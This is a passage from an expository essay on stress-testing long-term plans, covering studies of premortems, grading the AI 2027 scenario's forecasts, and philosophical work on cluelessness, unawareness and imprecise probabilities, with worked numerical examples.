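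Premortems can also give people excuses for failure. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or tried to solve anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined failing, while others imagined succeeding, imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. The premortem reduced overconfidence, most clearly compared with imagining success. But people who did it blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

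These participants worked alone on small personal tasks, so the finding may not apply to a team defending its plan. Outside causes also matter more in a long-term plan, and planners are expected to hedge against them. Still, a premortem that lists only outside causes of failure is a reason for suspicion.

Teams don't always act on the risks they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs. It is harder to cut a favourite feature than to list it as a risk, and this may also be true of government programmes.

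Practitioners tend to be more enthusiastic. EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that the technique was far better at bringing out risks. The review shows that busy organisations find premortems worth repeating, but it is weaker evidence that premortems improve plans, because it came from the community that was using and promoting them.

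### Does a scenario have to be accurate?

A scenario can be wrong about many things and still help people find a flaw in a plan. Shell's planners expected the oil disruption two years later than it came, but managers who prepared for it were better off than those who assumed it would never come. The designers of Exercise Cygnus made a more harmful error when they assumed that nobody could stop the virus. A scenario therefore most needs to be accurate about the things the plan depends on.

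*AI 2027*, unlike most scenarios, is specific enough to grade. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but that progress on the quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. At that rate, developments that the scenario fits into 24 months would take about 37 months.

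Some of the scenario's lessons are the same with or without the extra 13 months. A company that doesn't know whether it can trust an AI system that does its research needs a way to find out, whenever the problem arises. But the delay could determine whether a two-year verification programme is ready in time. A planner who used *AI 2027* to test such a programme might have rejected it as too slow.

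The 65 percent figure is at best a rough measure of how accurate the whole scenario will be. The AI Futures Project graded its own work, and an average can combine some measures ahead of schedule with others far behind. The group's later scenario, *AI 2040*, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if nobody slows down, rather than around the end of 2027. More importantly, the boldest claims in *AI 2027* concern what happens once AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the events of 2025 could hardly test those. *AI 2027* could be right about 2025 and wrong about the rest, or the other way round.

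Even a scenario meant only as a stress test is worth grading, because grading shows planners which dates to move and makes it harder to keep using the scenario after events have contradicted an important part of it.

### Do tested plans turn out better?

The experiments have measured people's confidence, the number and quality of the risks they find, and the choices they make in workshops and games. They haven't established whether long-term plans turn out better after a stress test.

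Comparing organisations that use these methods with those that don't can be misleading. Phadnis and colleagues discuss a study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may simply have more money and time for scenario planning. Harvard Business Review (2011) cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 large investments, in which returns were up to seven percentage points higher when organisations worked to reduce bias in their decisions. That comparison has a similar weakness, comes from a firm that sells advice, and covers efforts to reduce bias in general. Outside researchers struggle to make a fairer comparison because companies rarely publish their strategies and each runs scenario planning in its own way.

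A randomised trial would be better, but it would have to be very large. Suppose stress-testing cut the share of plans that fail from 40 to 30 percent, which would be a large effect. Researchers would need about 350 tested plans and 350 untested ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. No country has 700 pandemic plans to compare, and a trial of 50-year plans would take decades to produce a result.

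Even a single result is hard to interpret, because a good plan can fail through bad luck and a poor one can survive because nothing tested it. If the stress test leads planners to prevent a failure, critics may conclude that the danger was never real. The bank stress tests were an exception because events showed within months that they had been too mild, but this finding applies only to those particular tests.

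Researchers can learn more by repeating the torpedo experiment with other old plans. They could give teams a real plan from several decades ago, have some teams stress-test it and others only discuss it, and compare the flaws each group finds with what happened. The plan would have to be obscure, because anyone who knew how it ended could find its flaws without using a method.

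## Can a plan be robust against considerations nobody has thought of?

A stress test can find only flaws that somebody has thought to look for. Analysts tested plans for the Colorado River against 23,508 futures, but people chose which factors would vary. In the 1840s, doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic went straight from dissecting corpses to delivering babies. An administrator worried about the clinic's high death rate could have checked crowding, diet and ventilation and still missed the cause, because hardly anybody suspected that doctors carried disease on their hands.

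Crucial considerations are arguments or facts that would reverse a plan. For a plan about the far future, the most important one may be one that nobody has thought of. Philosophers discuss this problem in terms of *cluelessness*, which is being unable to tell which of two actions would have better consequences overall, and *unawareness*, which is not having thought of a possibility at all.

### Effects that cancel out

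In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays them both by a few seconds, and they delay other people. Eventually somebody conceives a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. That child affects many others, so the unforeseen effects are almost certainly much larger than the benefit to the old lady.

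The unforeseen effects of helping an old lady are very unlikely to balance exactly. Suppose each effect is equally likely to make the world better or worse by one unit. After 100 effects, the average gap between the total good and the total bad is about 8 units, and after 10,000 it is about 80. So nobody can be much more than 50 percent confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

The effects do cancel out in expected value, though. For every story in which helping her leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless, because the planner can give the two stories equal probabilities and ignore both.

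The philosopher James Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probabilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the rule gives contradictory probabilities. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, you could say the chance of red is one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (if you count ten colours). Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since even the statistics used in medical trials depend on something like it. She seems right about the old lady, because the two stories differ only in which action leads to the dictator.

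### Effects that don't

*Complex* cluelessness is more serious. It arises when people have some reasons to expect one action's unforeseen effects to be better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, but it isn't obvious how, because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since more people put more strain on the environment but also produce more inventions. Foreign donors might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. None of these arguments is matched by an equally plausible argument for the opposite effect, so the planner has no reason to assume that they cancel out.

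*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. The boundary is hard to draw. The old lady might be on her way to vote, for example, and people argue about whether older voters care enough about the future. But long-term plans are usually complex cases wherever the boundary lies, because planners can nearly always give specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects.

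### Two plans that can't be ranked

When the evidence doesn't support any particular probability, a planner can use *imprecise probabilities*, keeping a set of probabilities that fit the evidence instead of choosing one. The planner then needs a new decision rule. Under the *maximality rule*, they prefer one plan to another only if it has a higher expected value on every probability in the set.

Suppose a bold plan is worth −40 if a certain consideration holds and +10 if it doesn't. A cautious plan is worth +2 either way. The evidence is consistent with any probability from 10 to 30 percent that the consideration holds.

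| Plan | Value at 10% | Value at 20% | Value at 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | +5 | 0 | −5 |
| Bold, with an extra benefit of 1 | +6 | +1 | −4 |
| Cautious | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The bold plan is better than the cautious one at 10 percent and worse at 30 percent, so the planner can't rank them and may choose either. This is different from a tie. If the two plans were exactly equal, adding a benefit of 1 to the bold plan would make it the better one. But even with that addition, the bold plan is still better at 10 percent and worse at 30 percent, so the planner still can't rank them.

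*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) applies this rule to two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for seriously ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation gives out bed nets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Most people who want to do as much good as possible would choose the bed nets without hesitation.

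Mogensen argues that the maximality rule doesn't require donors to choose bed nets over granting wishes. Most of the difference in value between the two donations comes from their effects on the distant future, including any effect on the risk of human extinction. He cites Bostrom's estimate, which Bostrom considers conservative, that cutting this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. At that rate, changing the risk by one in 10 quadrillion matters as much as one child's life. Nobody can say whether bed nets raise or lower the risk by that much, so a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which granting wishes does more good.

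Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set has to be that wide and that he relies largely on intuition. His conclusion may also depend on the decision rule. A stricter rule allows an option only if it is the best one available under at least one of the probabilities in the set. That rule might exclude Make-A-Wish, because anyone who worried that bed nets would cause overpopulation should probably fund family planning instead. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without understating how uncertain people should be.

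The maximality rule can also go wrong when people make several decisions in a row. Mogensen describes an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose you think the chance of rain is anywhere between 10 and 90 percent. One bet pays you $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains, and a second bet does the reverse. If you take both, you gain $5 whatever the weather. But each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in your range, so the rule lets you turn down the first and then the second. Planners who use the rule should therefore compare whole sequences of decisions, or they may reject every step of a plan that is certain to leave them better off.

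### Possibilities missing from the list

Even a wide range of probabilities covers only possibilities that the planner can describe. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) adds a *catch-all*, which stands for everything nobody has thought of. It is hard to decide how likely the catch-all is and what value to assign it.

Reserving 10 percent for surprises and leaving the rest of the analysis alone can fail, because a new idea can change how a planner compares possibilities that were already on the list. The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson give an example. You see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for your birthday. The party would explain the secrecy, so an affair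 becomes less likely compared with an ordinary friendship. The philosopher Joe Roussos has raised the problem of unawareness for longtermists, who care about effects so distant that they can have thought of only a few of them.

Judging the missing considerations by the ones already on the list is also risky. DiGiovanni points out that people don't discover arguments at random. Someone who likes to act may think more readily of arguments for acting, while a nervous person notices dangers. People also keep getting ideas from the same friends and books.

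Suppose a team has found seven arguments for its plan and three against. If it was equally likely to notice both kinds, the arguments it hasn't found probably favour the plan too. But if it was five times as likely to notice a favourable argument, the arguments that exist are about two to one against the plan. The team can't correct for this bias unless it knows how strong it is.

DiGiovanni concludes that people who want the best consequences for everyone, at all times and places, should suspend judgement about which strategy would achieve that. But *Should you go with your best guess?* notes that people can still choose between unranked options for other reasons, which might include keeping a promise or looking after their families.

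### Bostrom's partial remedies

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom said he had no crisp answer to the problem of undiscovered crucial considerations, but he suggested doing a little of several things. One is funding more research to find them. This helps if the researchers find what matters most, but they have the same biases as everyone else, and they may reach the wrong answer if they stop halfway up a deliberation ladder. His slides also list "information hazards" as an area where further crucial considerations may lie, and some discoveries could be dangerous to make.

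Planners who are unsure which moral theory is right could also imagine a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and do whatever the delegates would agree on. Delegates with 10 percent of the seats could win the vote they care about most by giving way on others. This is a sensible way to avoid relying entirely on one theory, but a theory nobody has thought of gets no delegates.

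Bostrom also suggests paying more attention to near-term goals. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic, and hasn't worked out what altruism requires, could act on their selfish goals until they do. This makes it easier to choose, but only by changing the goal, which a ministry responsible for storing nuclear waste for thousands of years can't do.

His most practical suggestion is that planners should change their estimates by less than the latest argument seems to require, since crucial considerations keep turning up. Suppose a plan looks worth +10 until a new argument suggests that its value is −40. A planner who discounts the change by 90 percent arrives at +5 and goes ahead. But a planner who applies the same discount after hearing the arguments in the opposite order moves from −40 to −35 and drops the plan.

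To avoid this, the planner should discount the original estimate as well. But discounting an estimate towards zero never changes its sign, and discounting every plan equally never changes their ranking. Discounting matters only when the planner understands some plans much better than others, and so discounts them less. A speculative plan that looks worth +10 falls to +1 after a 90 percent discount, which puts it below a well-understood plan worth +2.

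Bostrom also tentatively suggested which developments the world should have more or less of. Besides international cooperation, he favoured the growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and faster progress in improving people's mental abilities by biological means. He wanted slower progress in nanotechnology and, less confidently, in synthetic biology.

Several of these conflict with each other. For example, synthetic biology might help to improve people's mental abilities, but it might also make extinction more likely. He had doubts about preventing small catastrophes partly because a small one could lead people to guard against a large one. The direct effects alone would have given him no reason for doubt. The items he marked "yes" may have similar drawbacks that he hadn't noticed.

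### Keeping options open

Bostrom's first piece of advice was not to act hastily, especially in ways that people can't undo. This advice helps with considerations nobody has thought of because planners can estimate its benefit without knowing what those considerations are.

Suppose a permanent version of a plan is worth +10 if it has no hidden flaw and −40 if it does. A reversible version costs more to run, so it is worth only +8 if all goes well, but if a flaw appears the planner can stop at −5. If *q* is the chance of a hidden flaw, the two versions are worth

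permanent: 10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

reversible: 8(1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 8 − 13*q*.

The reversible version is better whenever *q* is above about 5 percent. Planners who have no idea what the flaw might be may still agree that there is more than a 5 percent chance of one.

The calculation assumes that somebody notices the flaw in time. If they do so in half of cases and lose the full 40 in the rest, the reversible version is better only when *q* is above about 10 percent. Someone also has to be willing to stop the plan, which may be hard once jobs and reputations depend on it.

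Waiting can close options too. Mogensen retells a story in which a boy called Johann Kühberger saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger couldn't have kept his options open by thinking for another hour, because Hitler would have drowned. An open option is also useful only if the people who inherit it choose well. A government that keeps a stock of a dangerous virus for future research leaves its successors free to make a vaccine or a weapon.

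### Improving the people who will choose

Bostrom therefore suggests making civilisation better able to think wisely about such questions. He puts more weight on making people likely to use their powers well than on giving them more power. Wiser successors might discover the considerations people are missing today, and could then act on them.

This is probably the best of his remedies, because it doesn't require guessing what the missing considerations are. Some historical evidence supports it. Somebody who promoted science, education and peace in 1800 would probably approve of much of what followed. But the same growth in knowledge also made factory farms and nuclear weapons possible, and two centuries of history are weak evidence about the next hundred years.

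Planners also have to pursue wisdom through something more specific, such as a university or a citizens' assembly. A university can train people who are clever at defending bad ideas, and its graduates may have different goals from its founders. Bostrom still considers building capacity a reasonable guess, though he concedes that a crucial consideration discovered later could show it was the wrong thing to do.

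### Acting on the best estimate anyway

Greaves describes a sceptic who sees nothing special about complex cluelessness. On this view, each person settles on a probability for everything that matters, works out the expected values and acts on them. Mogensen calls a similar view the "Naïve Response", because it involves treating a guess as though the evidence supported it.

In the earlier example, the bold plan beats the cautious one if the probability of the bad consideration is below 16 percent. Two planners who guess 15 and 17 percent will therefore choose different plans, even if neither can justify the difference between their guesses.

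But imprecise probabilities have much the same weakness. If the planner's range runs from 10 to 15 percent, the bold plan wins at every probability in it, but if the range extends to 17 percent, the planner can't rank the plans. *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the exact boundaries are arbitrary but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number.

Greaves also notes that complex cluelessness is common in everyday life. People deciding whether to have children, or governments deciding whether to raise taxes to pay for schools, have good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most decide without much distress, and she suggests that anyone who felt paralysed every time would have a problem. Perhaps people who feel paralysed by decisions about charity are making the same mistake.

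We may also have evidence for a plan that doesn't depend on listing its consequences. DiGiovanni's 2026 standard for preferring one action to another is whether we would expect an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, to judge it better. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that people could reach that verdict indirectly. For example, a patient can reasonably trust a treatment with a good record without knowing how it works. However, no plan has a record of effects over thousands of years.

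It is reasonable to act on a best estimate when a decision can't wait, since refusing to choose also has unknown effects. But the planner should admit that the choice was partly arbitrary and be more willing than usual to change it.

### What a robustly good action would need

People often call an action "robustly good" when every argument they have considered supports it. This is good evidence that the action is good given those arguments. To show that it is also good given the considerations they have missed, they need some limit on how strongly those considerations could count against it.

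Suppose the listed effects of a plan are worth *L*, the chance that the list is missing something important is *q*, and the average effect of whatever is missing is *U*. The plan is then worth *L* + *qU*. If *L* is 10 and *q* is 20 percent, the plan is worthwhile as long as *U* is above −50. The planner doesn't need to know what is missing, but does need a reason to think its average effect isn't worse than that.

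Sometimes there is such a reason. The unlisted effects may be equally likely to follow from either choice, as with the old lady. The planner may be able to stop the plan before it does much harm. Or the goal may limit how much can be lost. A town that only wants reliable water until 2060 can lose at most its whole supply, so it can compare that loss with the expected benefit. Someone who counts every effect on everyone for all time has no comparable limit, because almost the whole value of the future could be at stake.

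When a goal is vague, it is harder to tell where it stops being good. DiGiovanni separates two conditions that people tend to confuse. An action has *outcome robustness* if the change it aims at would be good on balance. It has *implementation robustness* if it would bring about that change without side effects that outweigh the benefit. Even international peace could fail the first condition, because a world government could keep the peace by permanently crushing all opposition. And if more peace would be good, a particular ceasefire could still fail the second, because it might only give both armies time to rearm.

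A plan can be robust against considerations nobody has thought of if its goal is limited or its owners can correct it in time. Nobody has shown that a plan to make the whole future better can be robust against them.

### Are past surprises evidence about future ones?

Bostrom also mentions "pessimistic metainduction" in his slides. In the philosophy of science, this is the argument that most past theories turned out to be false, so today's theories probably are too. A planner might similarly reason that if new considerations kept reversing conclusions in the past, they will reverse today's conclusions too.

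Past reversals are a reason to be less confident in a plan, but not a reason to do the opposite, because a second reversal restores the original verdict. Suppose each new consideration has a 20 percent chance of reversing the verdict on a plan. The chance that today's verdict matches the final one is 80 percent if one consideration remains, 61 percent if three remain and just over 50 percent if ten remain.

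The examples that people remember are also a poor guide to how often reversals happen, because people retell the considerations that changed nothing less often than those that overturned a whole plan. Planners could get better evidence by recording every argument they examine and whether it affected the decision.

They could make a rough estimate of how many considerations they have missed by borrowing a method from ecologists. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams could separately list considerations about the same plan. If one finds 20, the other finds 15 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five are missing.

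The estimate will be too low if both teams have the same blind spots, so the second team should come from a different field and preferably a different country.
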